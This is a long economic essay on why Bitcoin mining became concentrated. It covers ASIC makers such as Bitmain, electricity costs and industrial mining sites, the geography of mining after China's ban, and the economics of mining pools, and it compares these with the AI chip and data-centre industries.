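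The early ASICs improved quickly because their designers had started with old manufacturing methods. Chip makers label each generation of manufacturing in nanometres, and smaller numbers generally mean smaller transistors that need less power. Mining chips went from 130 nanometres in 2013 to 16 in mid-2015, which was close to the best that any factory could then do. After that, apart from gains in design, they could improve only as fast as chip manufacturing did. By 2024 they had reached 3 nanometres. In 2025 five companies brought out machines that use a little over ten joules per trillion guesses, according to TheEnergyMag's *From Exahash to Gigawatt* (2026). A machine that uses 13 joules needs about a 300,000th of the energy that the Intel processor needed for the same number of guesses.

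### How a new chip makes the old one unprofitable

A graphics card from 2012 makes as many guesses per second as it did when new, but it became useless for mining because other people bought better hardware. At 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, the price Taylor uses, the electricity for a billion guesses per second cost about $1.42 a day on the graphics card, 22 cents on the FPGA board and 4 cents on the early ASIC. Once daily revenue for that many guesses fell below $1.42, owners of graphics cards lost money on electricity alone, while ASIC owners could keep expanding long afterwards. Each expansion raised the difficulty and lowered everyone's revenue further. Later ASICs made earlier ones unprofitable in the same way.

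At the difficulty and price of late November 2026, a miner earns about 2.6 cents a day for each trillion guesses per second. An Antminer S9 uses 2.35 kilowatt-hours a day to make guesses at that rate, so it covers its electricity only where power costs less than about 1.1 cents a kilowatt-hour. A machine that uses 13 joules per trillion guesses covers its electricity at prices up to 8.3 cents.

A mining machine's value depends partly on when it is delivered. From 2009 to 2017, mining difficulty rose by an average of 13.7 per cent every two weeks. At that rate, Taylor calculates, a machine earns 57 per cent of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months and another 25 per cent in the next three. A customer who received the same machine three months late would lose more than half its value. Large mining companies negotiated to get the first batches. Capponi and colleagues' assumption that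 small miners can buy new machines on equal terms did not hold in those years.

Early delivery is worth less when difficulty stops rising. In October 2026 difficulty was about 5 per cent lower than a year earlier. A machine that arrives three months late then misses three months of earnings out of several years. Large miners may still get better prices, but receiving machines first no longer gives them most of the profit.

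### High design costs and low unit costs

Before a factory can print a new chip, it needs a set of masks, the stencils for the circuit. The set for the first ASIC from Butterfly Labs, an American company, cost about $500,000. That is $500 a machine if the company sells 1,000 machines and $5 if it sells 100,000. Engineers' salaries and failed prototypes add to the fixed cost, and their cost per machine also falls as sales grow.

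At first, amateurs could raise enough money to develop a mining chip. Three people in China founded ASICMiner in July 2012, partly to prevent Butterfly Labs from becoming the only supplier, and raised about $160,000 by selling shares online. Avalon, whose founders later built the company Canaan, paid for its chip by selling 300 machines in advance. Taylor counted more than 37 attempts to make a mining ASIC by 2017, but only two main publicly known contenders, Bitmain and BitFury, at the most advanced level.

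Many of the others failed because they were late or their chips used too much power. Butterfly Labs' chip used four to eight times as much power as planned, and the company took nearly a year to clear its orders. HashFast's and CoinTerra's 28-nanometre chips should have beaten BitFury's 55-nanometre chip, but they used more energy per guess. By the time they launched, BitFury had also had several months to install its chips in large numbers and drive up the difficulty. HashFast and CoinTerra both went out of business.

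A large company is more likely to survive a mistake like this. CoinDesk's *Bitmain By the Numbers* (2018) reports that Bitmain lost about $250 million in 2017 and again in 2018 on unsold stock and advance payments to suppliers. It remained the market leader. Canaan, a much smaller maker, lists similar dangers in its annual report for 2025: a new chip may fail when the factory first produces it, the few factories that can make it may lack capacity, and the company may be unable to afford the research needed to keep up.

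High fixed costs explain why there are few makers, but not why one of them has four fifths of the market or why it sells its machines to other miners at all.

### Why the best chip maker sells to its rivals

The head of the blockchain company Sia once described the makers of mining equipment as "selling money printing machines" and advised buyers to ask why. Arnosti and Weinberg show that the maker of the best hardware would usually sell it even if it had the cheap electricity and the skills to mine profitably. A lack of either is a common explanation for why chip makers sell their machines.

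Their model adds a stage before the contest for the fixed prize. In this stage, each miner can make hardware at some cost and sets a price for selling it to others. All the miners then decide whose hardware to run and how much of it. Suppose the leading maker can produce a unit of guessing power for 0.2, while ten others can each produce one for 0.3. Running a unit costs everyone 0.7, and the prize is 1.

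If the leader keeps its hardware to itself, its total cost is 0.9 a unit and everyone else's is 1. The share formula gives it 17.4 per cent of the mining power and a profit of 0.030. The leader could also sell hardware to its rivals, who would make their own if it charged more than 0.3 a unit. At just under that price, their costs barely change, so the leader can mine as much as before. It also earns about 0.1 on every unit they buy, which adds 0.076 and more than triples its profit.

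Economists call this Bertrand competition. The seller with the lowest cost takes the whole market by pricing just below the runner-up's cost, and its margin is roughly the difference between their costs. A seller with a slightly lower cost therefore wins every sale but earns only a small margin.

The leader does not always gain by selling its hardware. In one of the paper's examples, the leader also has the cheapest electricity, and its hardware would bring a third miner into a market that would otherwise have two. Selling would reduce its share of mining from 67 to 64 per cent, and the sales would not quite make up for the loss. Arnosti and Weinberg prove that such cases need unusual conditions. With three or more active miners, they arise only if everyone shut out of mining has both higher running costs than all the active miners and hardware that is no cheaper to make, so a single outsider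 with cheap electricity and no chip of its own is enough to make selling worthwhile.

In the model, a leader may also set a low price for a reason unrelated to competition from other makers. Some leaders would earn most by charging the full price and promising not to mine, since customers pay more when they face one fewer rival. But nobody can check such a promise. Such a leader can instead cut its price until customers buy so much hardware that the leader would no longer gain from mining.

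### Bitmain and its rivals

Bitmain's draft prospectus of September 2018, for a share listing that it never completed, put the company's market share at about 75 per cent. Euromoney's *Bitmain listing lifts lid on crypto finances* identifies the exact figure, 74.5 per cent, as the consultancy Frost & Sullivan's estimate of its share of sales revenue in 2017. The figure covers equipment for all cryptocurrencies, so it does not measure the share of Bitcoin's guesses made on Bitmain machines, although people often quote it that way. BitMEX's *Unboxing Bitmain’s IPO* (2018) reports that the company separately claimed 77 per cent for Bitcoin alone.

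Bitmain, the dominant maker, sold machines to its competitors while also mining itself, as the model predicts. It earned $53 million from mining in 2016 and $199 million in 2017, which Arnosti and Weinberg calculate as 9.6 and 6.2 per cent of the world's mining revenue. Machine sales rose from 79 per cent of its revenue in 2015 to 94 per cent in the first half of 2018.

Other explanations fit these figures too. Bitmain may have run short of cheap power, or it may have preferred cash from customers to the risk that the price of bitcoin would fall before its machines had paid for themselves. Taylor, writing a year before the prospectus, thought the industry was instead moving towards companies that designed chips for their own data centres. He described several that did this because they could fit the chip to the building, start mining sooner and avoid testing every machine to a customer's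 specification. BitFury worked like this, so the model describes Bitmain better than it describes the industry.

It also predicts that the leader will take the whole market, but a quarter of the market went to other companies. One likely reason is that production is limited. Capponi and colleagues note that in the boom of early 2021, Bitmain doubled its prices and sold machines months before it could deliver them. Customers who would not wait had to buy from another company.

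Another reason is that the best machine for a miner depends on the price of electricity. Suppose machine A uses 15 joules per trillion guesses and machine B uses 20, but B costs $8 less for each trillion guesses per second. Over four years, A saves about 175 kilowatt-hours for each trillion guesses per second. At 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, that saving is worth $10.50, so A is the better buy. At 3 cents, it is worth only $5.25, so B is better. A maker with a less efficient chip can therefore survive by selling it cheaply to miners with very cheap power. Arnosti and Weinberg's model doesn't allow the best machine to depend on the price of electricity, because it adds the cost of hardware to the cost of running it as if the two were unrelated.

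In the Cambridge survey of June 2024, Bitmain had 82.0 per cent, MicroBT 15.0 and Canaan 2.1. That makes the HHI about 6,950, equivalent to fewer than one and a half companies of equal size. The survey doesn't show whether Bitmain's share had grown since 2018, because it measured machines in use for Bitcoin, while the prospectus measured one year's sales. The firms surveyed had about 48 per cent of the network's computing power, and three quarters of their activity was in the United States, so Bitmain's share could be quite different in Russia or China.

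Since then, competitors have narrowed the technical gap. Five makers had similarly efficient machines in 2025: Bitmain, MicroBT, Canaan, Bitdeer and the American company Auradine. If the runner-up's chip is nearly as good as the leader's, Bertrand competition should leave very little profit for either. According to TheEnergyMag, the market had turned decisively in favour of buyers by late 2025. In the summer of 2026 Yang Zuoxing, the founder of MicroBT, said that gross margins on mining machines had plunged, according to the Chinese industry newsletter 吴说 (2026). This is what the theory predicts, but falling mining revenue would have hurt margins anyway. A better test will be whether margins stay low after the price of bitcoin recovers.

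Weak demand may also explain why the smaller makers now mine more. In 2021 Canaan's official policy was not to mine for itself. Canaan (2026) reported first-quarter revenue of $19.1 million from mining and $42.9 million from selling machines. Bitdeer, led by Bitmain co-founder Wu Jihan, both designs chips and mines on a large scale. Mining by the smaller makers departs only slightly from the model, in which the leader's price equals the runner-up's production cost, so the runner-up loses nothing by mining with its own machines.

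A dominant chip maker can raise prices, decide who gets new machines first and, in the worst case, interfere with machines it has already sold. In 2017 researchers found a hidden function that would have let Bitmain shut down its machines remotely. Owners can partly protect themselves by replacing the software that controls the machines. In the Cambridge survey, only 44 per cent of computing power ran the manufacturer's software.

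### Who makes AI chips

The industry that sells chips to AI developers is also concentrated. Nvidia, the largest designer, sold about $194 billion of chips and networking equipment for data centres in the year to January 2026, according to its accounts. AMD, its closest direct competitor, reported $16.6 billion for its entire data-centre division in 2025, including ordinary server processors.

Revenue overstates Nvidia's lead because Google mainly uses its AI chips, called TPUs, itself or rents them out, so they hardly appear in sales figures. Early in 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips provided a little over 60 per cent of the computing power of all AI chips in existence, and that Google's and Amazon's provided much of the rest. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, has a far smaller share. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress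 in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

Measured by computing power, AI chips are less concentrated than mining machines, but the difference disappears at the manufacturing stage. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes Bitmain's chips, according to BloombergQuint's *Bitmain’s Prospectus Reveals a Lot About Bitcoin’s Wild Ride*. It also makes chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google, so if it stopped production, a developer could not escape the shortage by switching from Nvidia to AMD. AI chips have two further bottlenecks that mining chips don't have, very fast memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor. The memory comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and TSMC does most of the packaging.

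### What protects each leader

A miner can replace a Bitmain machine with one from MicroBT in an afternoon, because both do the same calculation and neither has to exchange results with the machine beside it. Bitmain therefore has to compete for every sale on price, efficiency and delivery, and can lose its position within one or two generations of chips.

Nvidia's customers find it hard to switch suppliers. Since 2007, programmers have written software for its chips with its CUDA tools, and a buyer who switches has to rewrite or at least retest that software. Training also requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, and Nvidia sells the connections between them as well as the chips. A competitor with an equally fast chip therefore has to offer a discount that covers the cost of switching. AMD's October 2025 deal with OpenAI suggests how large that discount can be. AMD gave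 OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each as OpenAI installs six gigawatts of AMD chips and meets other targets.

Google is protected in a different way, because it is its own biggest customer and can pay for a new chip without any outside sales. It still supplies competitors. Anthropic, which sells AI models that compete with Google's, announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's TPU chips. Arnosti and Weinberg's reasoning fits this case, since Anthropic could have bought from Nvidia or Amazon and Google would have gained little by refusing.

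The reasoning is less reliable when chips are scarce. In the model, a rival that cannot buy from the leader can buy all the chips it wants from the runner-up at a slightly higher cost. If the runner-up has sold out too, the leader's refusal to sell does real harm. Long-term contracts for TSMC's capacity and for memory can then protect a leader as well as a better chip can, since a newcomer with a good design may have nowhere to make it.

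### Chips with one use and chips with many

When a Bitcoin ASIC no longer earns enough to pay for its electricity, its owner can only move it somewhere with cheaper power, use it to mine a smaller currency that has the same puzzle, or scrap it. An AI chip can train a language model one month and answer users' questions or simulate the weather the next. It loses value as better chips appear, and they may push down the price of the words it produces, but no difficulty adjustment cuts its output. A five-year-old chip running the same model produces as many words per second as it did when new.

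This makes it easier to enter AI development without owning hardware. Cloud companies can rent out a chip by the hour because they know someone else will want it afterwards, so a small developer can hire a thousand chips for a month and give them back. It also means developers of open-weight models have to bid against everyone else who wants the same chips, including much richer companies with closed models, whereas miners who buy ASICs compete only with other miners.

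### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Governments have banned Bitcoin mining and taxed mining equipment, but mining had no close equivalent of these controls. They matter for open-weight AI in particular because the best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies.

For several years those companies could get around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop this. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is interim, so the government can still revise it.

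Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This forecast is for the worst case, and the sources may want the rule softened. The dates of Moonshot's next releases will be the first real evidence.

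The export controls may increase concentration by reducing the number of companies that can afford to publish strong models. But they also work against it by giving Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, which helps pay for a second line of chips and software. Huawei has difficulty with production because it cannot legally use TSMC and depends mainly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose methods are less advanced. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip that TSMC had made. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a chip designer with ties to Bitmain. Sophgo denied having done business with Huawei.

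GLM-5, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in February 2026, is weak evidence that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's for the largest models. Some reports say Z.ai trained it entirely on Huawei chips. But at the launch, according to Reuters, Z.ai mentioned using chips from Huawei and other Chinese designers for inference, which means running the finished model. Inference is a much easier test than training, because a host can run a copy of the model on a small group of chips. Huawei's chips can support some training, since Z.ai said a month earlier that it had trained a smaller model, the image generator GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware.

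## Why home miners gave way to industrial sites

An ASIC makes as many guesses in a spare bedroom as in a warehouse, but a home miner pays far more to run it than an industrial miner does. Electricity is the largest part of that cost difference.

### One machine at two electricity prices

Bitmain's Antminer S21 XP makes 270 trillion guesses a second and draws 3,645 watts, or 87.48 kilowatt-hours a day. Belov (2026), in *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*, calculates that the machine earned $5.14 a day at the rate of 6 December 2026. A mining company with a good power contract might pay 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, or $4.37 a day, leaving 77 cents. The average American household paid about 17 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2025. At that price, the electricity would cost $14.87 a day and the owner would lose $9.73.

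That was an unusually bad time to mine. Bitcoin had fallen to $40,907 the day before, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Falls to $40,906.74, On Course for Worst Week* (2026). The table repeats the calculation for two better dates, using revenue from CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* (2026) for November and from Farahani's *Hashrate Index Roundup (August 31, 2026)* for August.

| Date in 2026 | Daily revenue per petahash per second | Daily revenue of one S21 XP | Left after power at 5 cents | Left after power at 17 cents | Break-even power price |
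|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August | $39.36 | $10.63 | $6.25 | −$4.24 | 12.1 cents |
| 30 November | $25.70 | $6.94 | $2.57 | −$7.93 | 7.9 cents |
| 6 December | $19.04 | $5.14 | $0.77 | −$9.73 | 5.9 cents |

The owner still has to pay for the machine. Each $1,000 of its price takes 160 days to earn back at the industrial margin for August, and almost 1,300 days at the margin for December.

The household would cover its electricity only if a petahash per second earned about $55 a day. At late November's difficulty, that would require a bitcoin price of about $126,000, roughly the record set in October 2025. Home mining has covered its electricity at times. VanEck's *Mid-December 2025 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2025) put the break-even power price of a 2022 machine, the S19 XP, at about 12 cents per kilowatt-hour in December 2024. The S21 XP uses about 37 per cent less energy per guess, so it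 would have broken even at about 19 cents, and the household would have made nearly $2 a day before paying for the machine. A household with average power costs can therefore mine in a boom but has to switch off in a slump, when an industrial site can often keep running.

The one exception is a household that would otherwise run plain electric heaters. A mining machine turns almost all its electricity into heat, so this household spends nothing extra on power and keeps the whole $5.14. This works only in cold weather, and not if the alternative is a heat pump, which gives several times as much heat for the same electricity.

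Even ordinary industrial prices are too high in a slump. American industrial customers paid between 8 and 9 cents on average in 2025, and at 8.5 cents the S21 XP lost money on both of the later dates in the table. Miners therefore look for power that few others can use, such as the output of a dam far from any city. They also try to connect directly to a power plant or a high-voltage line to avoid paying for local wires, which account for much of a household's bill. Such a connection needs its own transformer and contract, so it makes sense only for a few hundred machines or more. A one-megawatt site, which is small by industry standards, runs 274 machines.

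### What else a large miner saves

Large orders can get better terms from chip makers. In January 2024 the American mining company CleanSpark ordered 60,000 Bitmain machines for $193.2 million, with an option to buy 100,000 more at the same price. The option protected CleanSpark if prices rose, and someone buying two machines could not have got such an option. But Mellerud observes in *The Past, Present, and Future of Bitcoin Mining Competitive Structures* (about 2023) that miners of any size can rarely negotiate the price itself.

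Cooling costs less per machine in a building designed for it, where one wall of large fans serves thousands of machines. Staff on site can also replace a broken part within hours, while a home miner may have to post the machine to a repair shop. How much a quick repair saves depends on the margin between revenue and electricity cost, because a stopped machine uses no electricity. At 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, two weeks out of action would have cost the owner $36 at November's revenue and $11 at December's.

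Large miners can also earn money by switching off. When electricity is scarce, some grid operators pay big customers to reduce their use, and a miner can stop at once without spoiling any work. In August 2023, during a heatwave in Texas, the mining company Riot earned $31.7 million in credits from such payments and from selling back power it had bought in advance. It also mined 333 bitcoins that month, worth about $9 million. That month was unusual, but Mellerud notes that this flexibility often lowers the overall price miners pay for power.

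The last advantage is access to capital markets. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) describes a slump in which a new machine took more than 1,000 days to pay for itself, though the next halving of the subsidy was only about 850 days away. CleanSpark had just raised over $1 billion by selling convertible notes (loans the lender can exchange for shares) and paid off a credit line secured on its bitcoins. A small miner with the same problem would probably have had to sell coins or machines.

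Borrowing also makes large miners fragile. Core Scientific was the largest listed miner, with about 5.6 per cent of the network on Mellerud's figures, and it filed for bankruptcy in December 2022. Large miners also have expenses that small ones don't, such as head offices and interest. Bloomberg's *Crypto Rout Squeezes Bitcoin Miners as AI Pivot Gains Urgency* (2025) reports that in December 2025 total costs exceeded revenue at most of the listed miners that one data provider tracked. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that costs keep falling as a company grows. I expect most of the savings to come from the first well-run site with cheap power, and much less from the tenth.

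Most of these savings also apply to any machine at the site, whoever owns it. Someone with ten machines can pay a hosting company to run them in its building and share its cooling, repair staff and power contract. Industrial sites could in principle hold the machines of thousands of small owners.

### Who owns the machines

The count of eleven large organisations controlling more than half of the computing power comes from Hileman and Rauchs's *Global Cryptocurrency Benchmarking Study* (2017), which surveyed nearly 150 cryptocurrency companies and individuals. Miners reported their own size, and the largest ones may not have answered. If the reports were accurate, the Nakamoto coefficient for owners was at most eleven, since a few bigger miners outside the survey would lower it.

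In the 2022 version of their study, Makarov and Schoar instead used the blockchain to trace payouts from the 20 largest pools to individual miners. They used a separate algorithm for each pool because pools divide rewards differently. About 50 miners, or 0.1 per cent of the total, had close to half of the capacity, and the top 10 per cent had 90 per cent. That implies about 50,000 miners, of whom the bottom 45,000 shared the remaining 10 per cent.

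Makarov and Schoar call Bitcoin mining highly concentrated, which is a fair description of who earns the money. But about 50 miners would have to act together to control the network, far more than in most industries whose concentration worries economists.

The tracing can understate or overstate concentration. Makarov and Schoar group addresses that send coins in the same transaction, so a company that keeps its addresses apart can look like several smaller miners. A hosting company that collects coins for its customers can look like one large miner. The difference between eleven and fifty may come entirely from the methods, so it is poor evidence that ownership became less concentrated between the two studies.

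Both are also old. The survey is from 2017, and the blockchain data end in June 2021, while miners were still leaving China.

More recent company filings show that the largest listed miners have gained share. Bitdeer's tenth of the network and MARA's 5 per cent together exceed the 13 per cent that Mellerud gives for the four largest listed miners a few years earlier. HIVE, a smaller listed company, mined 1,070 bitcoins in the third quarter of 2026, according to Basis Desk's *HIVE Q3 Bitcoin Revenue Drops to $76M Despite 49% Output Rise* (2026), or about 2.6 per cent of the scheduled total.

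Company filings are hard to compare because they report different things. NewsBTC's *BitFuFu's October Bitcoin Mining Output Falls Despite Steady Hashrate* (2026) reports that BitFuFu managed a hash rate of 19.5 exahashes, about 2 per cent of the network, but produced 137 bitcoins, about 1 per cent of the month's coins. These shares can differ because a company may manage machines that belong to its customers, and because machines don't run all the time. Private companies and governments mostly publish nothing, so nobody can calculate an HHI for owners from filings alone.

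Mellerud expects ownership to stay fragmented because anyone can enter and miners who merge cannot make the network pay them more. The share formula supports the argument about mergers. Five miners with equal costs each keep 4 per cent of the prize as profit. If two of them merge and their costs stay the same, four equal miners remain, and each keeps 6.25 per cent. The merged company earns less than the 8 per cent its two halves earned together, because its rivals expand. But under the same formula, a miner with lower costs can grow large without merging, and Mellerud's argument does not rule that out.

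### Local power, politics and the move out of China

Miners can use cheap electricity only until the local supply runs out or the government objects. Ethiopia's new dam attracted miners, but a freeze on new permits in 2025 stopped mining from expanding further. Kazakhstan rationed miners' electricity. Philpot (2026) reports in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* that Kazakhstan's hash rate fell by 29 per cent in a year. Iran's fell by 71 per cent, mainly because American and Israeli strikes in February 2026 damaged the energy supply.

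China had by far the largest share of mining, which Makarov and Schoar estimate at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity from 2015 to April 2020. They inferred miners' locations from the exchanges where they sold their coins, assuming that people tend to use exchanges in their own region. They were able to check this assumption because the authorities in Xinjiang cut off electricity for more than two days in April 2021, after a coal mine disaster. Miners who stopped working at that moment were almost certainly in China, and their earlier sales fit the assumption.

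A few weeks later the Chinese government cracked down on mining nationwide. The network's hash rate fell by about half, and on 3 July 2021 difficulty dropped by about 28 per cent, the largest cut in Bitcoin's history. The lower difficulty made mining more profitable everywhere else. Owners shipped machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and Russia, and by the end of the year the hash rate had recovered.

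Philpot puts the United States' share of the network in June 2026 at 36.7 per cent, Russia's at 17.2 and China's at 12.2. The next seven countries, led by Paraguay with 4.7 per cent, together have 19 per cent. These shares give a country-level HHI of about 1,850 and a Nakamoto coefficient of 2. When China had at least 60 per cent, the HHI was at least 3,600 and the coefficient was 1. The ban therefore spread mining across more countries, though Beijing probably did not intend this.

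Hashrate Index estimates these shares by combining data from pools, machine sales and the use of control software (*Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026). Miners in countries that forbid mining have reason to hide, so the figure for China is probably among the least reliable. China's remaining share suggests that a ban can shrink mining without ending it. In Venezuela, the hash rate rose from about 5 to 6 exahashes around the time the government reaffirmed its ban, apparently because the state does most of the mining there.

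### From mining to hosting AI

Miners hold land with large grid connections, which AI companies badly want because a new connection can take years to get. Listed miners have announced more than $70 billion of contracts for AI and similar computing, according to Philpot, and ChinaTechNews's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) puts the figure for one company, Hut 8, at $26.6 billion. Contracts this large run for many years, and the builder has to finish the data centre before most of the money arrives.

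Bitcoin miners already earn some of their revenue from AI. *Bitcoin Miners Now Earn a Third of Their Revenue From AI* (Daodu, 2026) describes this change across the industry. At IREN, quarterly revenue from renting out AI computing rose from $71 million to $200 million, while mining revenue fell from $67 million to about $28 million (NewsBTC, *IREN's Bitcoin Mining Revenue Falls as AI Cloud Sales Nearly Triple*, 2026).

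Core Scientific, which left bankruptcy in 2024, shows why the switch is attractive. It now earns most of its money from colocation, in which customers install their own chips in its buildings and usually pay for the electricity too. NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026) reports colocation revenue of $215.4 million for the third quarter of 2026 and 485 megawatts of billed capacity, or about $444,000 a megawatt. A megawatt of S21 XPs would have earned about $268,000 in a quarter at late August's rate. Electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour would have cost $110,000, leaving $158,000. At late November's rate, $65,000 would have been left.

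The comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage. The miner still has to pay for machines out of the $158,000, but an AI data centre, even without the chips, can cost more than ten times as much per megawatt to build as a mining shed. It needs backup power, fast network connections and much better cooling.

Mining and AI also have different electricity needs. Ethan Vera of the mining services company Luxor, whom Philpot quotes, points out that miners can power down instantly and that the AI capacity replacing them can't yet do so. AI is therefore likely to take the sites with steady power and good connections, leaving mining with remote or irregular supplies. VanEck's *Mid-May 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026) predicts that state-backed miners will replace American companies that leave. So far the shift between countries is small. The American share of hashrate was 37.8 per cent in late 2025,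 according to Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025), and had fallen by only about a point by June 2026.

Mining companies that switch to AI computing become landlords or suppliers to much larger firms. In November 2025, for instance, IREN agreed to provide Microsoft with $9.7 billion of computing over five years. A few AI companies may end up deciding what runs in buildings owned by several former miners.

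### How much electricity matters in each industry

If an S21 XP costs $4,000 and lasts five years, the machine costs $800 a year. Its electricity costs about $1,600 a year at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is two thirds of the total. If the machine costs $8,000, electricity is half. Electricity also took up 60 per cent of HIVE's mining revenue in the third quarter of 2026, when its power bill was $45.6 million, according to Basis Desk's figures.

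Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, cost $6.4 billion and that its computing equipment can draw 170 megawatts. Spread over five years, the capital cost is $1.28 billion a year. If cooling and other overheads add 30 per cent to the power, electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $97 million a year, or 7 per cent of capital and electricity costs combined. At 10 cents, electricity's share would be 13 per cent.

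Halving the price of power would therefore cut the miner's costs by a quarter to a third, and the AI data centre's by less than 4 per cent. In the share formula, a miner whose costs are a third below break-even ends up with a third of the network. Cheap electricity gives no such advantage in AI. A company that has spent billions on chips loses more by leaving them idle while it waits for a grid connection than it would save with cheaper power. This helps explain why AI companies pay so much for miners' sites.

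### Who owns AI computing capacity

AI involves much more money than Bitcoin mining. Bitcoin miners earned about $17.2 billion in 2025, according to The Block's *2026 Bitcoin Mining Outlook* (2025). Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $400 billion on capital investment that year, largely in data centres. According to an item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that went on renting other companies' machines, so the largest users of AI computing are not always its largest owners.

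*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 large AI systems built since 2019. Companies owned 80 per cent of the computing power in 2025, up from 40 per cent in 2019, and governments and universities had most of the rest. The United States had about 75 per cent and China 15 per cent. The data cover only a fraction of the world's systems and are more than a year old, but the American lead is too large for modest gaps in coverage to explain. AI computing was about as concentrated in the United States as Bitcoin mining had been in China before the ban.

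Individual sites also differ greatly in computing power. Horinger has the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip of 2022. Huawei designs and owns the chips at Horinger. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Horinger had 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 matches about 1.2 million H100s. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPU chips, shipped enough TPUs to match 2 million H100s, or about 25 Horingers.

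Epoch bases its estimates on satellite images, a model of how much power the visible cooling equipment can support, and what is known about chip supplies. The errors could be large, but they are very unlikely to account for a fourteenfold gap. Epoch expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, which would still be about an eighth of Colossus 2's current size.

Governments can favour one use of electricity over another. In the spring of 2021, Inner Mongolia was among the first Chinese regions to expel Bitcoin miners, because they used too much power. An AI data centre in Horinger, in the same region, now draws as much power as 47,000 of the latest mining machines, and the government wants it to grow.

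## Why miners join pools, and what pool size shows

A small miner can get cheap power and good cooling by renting space at an industrial site. But unlike the site's large customers, a miner with a few machines working alone can run them for years and earn nothing, because the network pays only for whole blocks. Pools solve this by averaging out many miners' luck. Cong, He and Li (2019), in *Decentralized Mining in Centralized Pools*, report that pools grew from 5 per cent of the network's hash rate in June 2011 to almost 100 per cent by late 2015. A few pool operators therefore direct most of the hash rate, although other people own most of the machines.

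### Mining alone

At late November's difficulty, one millionth of the network's hash rate is about 1,040 trillion guesses a second, roughly the output of four S21 XPs. The network finds about 52,600 blocks a year, so a miner running those four machines would find one about every 19 years on average.

Blocks arrive at random and independently, so if a miner expects λ blocks in some period, the chance of finding none is e^(−λ). For one year that is e^(−0.0526), or 94.9 per cent. If the machines last five years and difficulty doesn't change, there is a 77 per cent chance that they never find a block.

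At the price of 27 November, their average income is about $9,800 a year, against $6,100 for electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour. *Socially Optimal Mining Pools* (2017) points out that someone who cared only about the average would mine alone and save the pool's fee. Most people care about more than the average. *Analysis of Bitcoin Pooled Mining Reward Systems* (Rosenfeld, 2011) adds that a miner without regular payments can't easily tell whether the equipment is working, and that the wait is emotionally taxing.

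Cong and colleagues estimated this for one Antminer S9 in early 2018, when it earned an average of $9.26 a day. An owner with $100,000 and a fairly ordinary dislike of risk would value solo mining no more than a guaranteed $4.00 a day, while a large pool would provide nearly the full $9.26. With electricity at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, a more cautious owner would regard solo mining as a loss of $1.70 a day and pooled mining as a gain of $5.30. Pools therefore help spread the ownership of machines among more people, because they make mining worthwhile for those who could not tolerate the risk of mining alone.

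A few people mine alone anyway. Independent miners found 41 blocks in 2026 up to 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *Independent Bitcoin Miners Find 41 Blocks So Far in 2026* (2026), while the whole network found roughly 48,000. A company with 5 per cent of the network's computing power can expect to find 216 blocks in 30 days, and the actual number typically differs from that by only about 7 per cent. Such a company has little need to join anyone else's pool, and MARA runs a private one.

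### How a pool measures and pays for work

The pool's operator prepares a block template, which lists the payments to include and assigns the reward to the pool. Miners then search for a solution to that block. To measure their work, the operator asks them to submit "shares", which are hashes that meet a much easier target than the network's. Miners can find shares only by making real guesses. A miner who finds a full solution can't redirect the reward, because changing the payout address would change the block's header and invalidate the solution.

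Suppose the operator sets a target that the four machines meet about every four seconds. They will submit about 21,000 shares a day, and luck will usually change that number by less than 1 per cent. About one share in 145 million will also be a valid block.

The obvious way for a pool to pay its miners is to divide each reward according to the shares they have submitted since the pool's last block. Rosenfeld showed how miners can exploit this. Just after a block, few shares have been submitted towards the next reward, so a new one is worth more than average. After a long unlucky stretch, a new share is worth less, because the reward will be split among many shares and the next block is no closer. A miner can leave once the pool has received 43.5 per cent of the shares it needs on average to find a block, mine elsewhere, and return after the next block. With perfect timing, this earns 28 per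 cent more than a fair reward, at the expense of the miners who stay.

Pay-per-last-N-shares (PPLNS) removes the incentive by dividing each reward among the most recent N shares, regardless of how many blocks the pool has found during that time. Miners' income still depends on the pool's luck, so everyone earns less in a week when the pool finds fewer blocks than expected.

Under pay-per-share (PPS), the operator takes on the risk instead, paying miners a fixed price for every share whether or not the pool finds any blocks. Full pay-per-share (FPPS) also passes transaction fees on to miners (The Block, *Binance launches Ethereum mining pool, with lower fees than rivals*, 2020).

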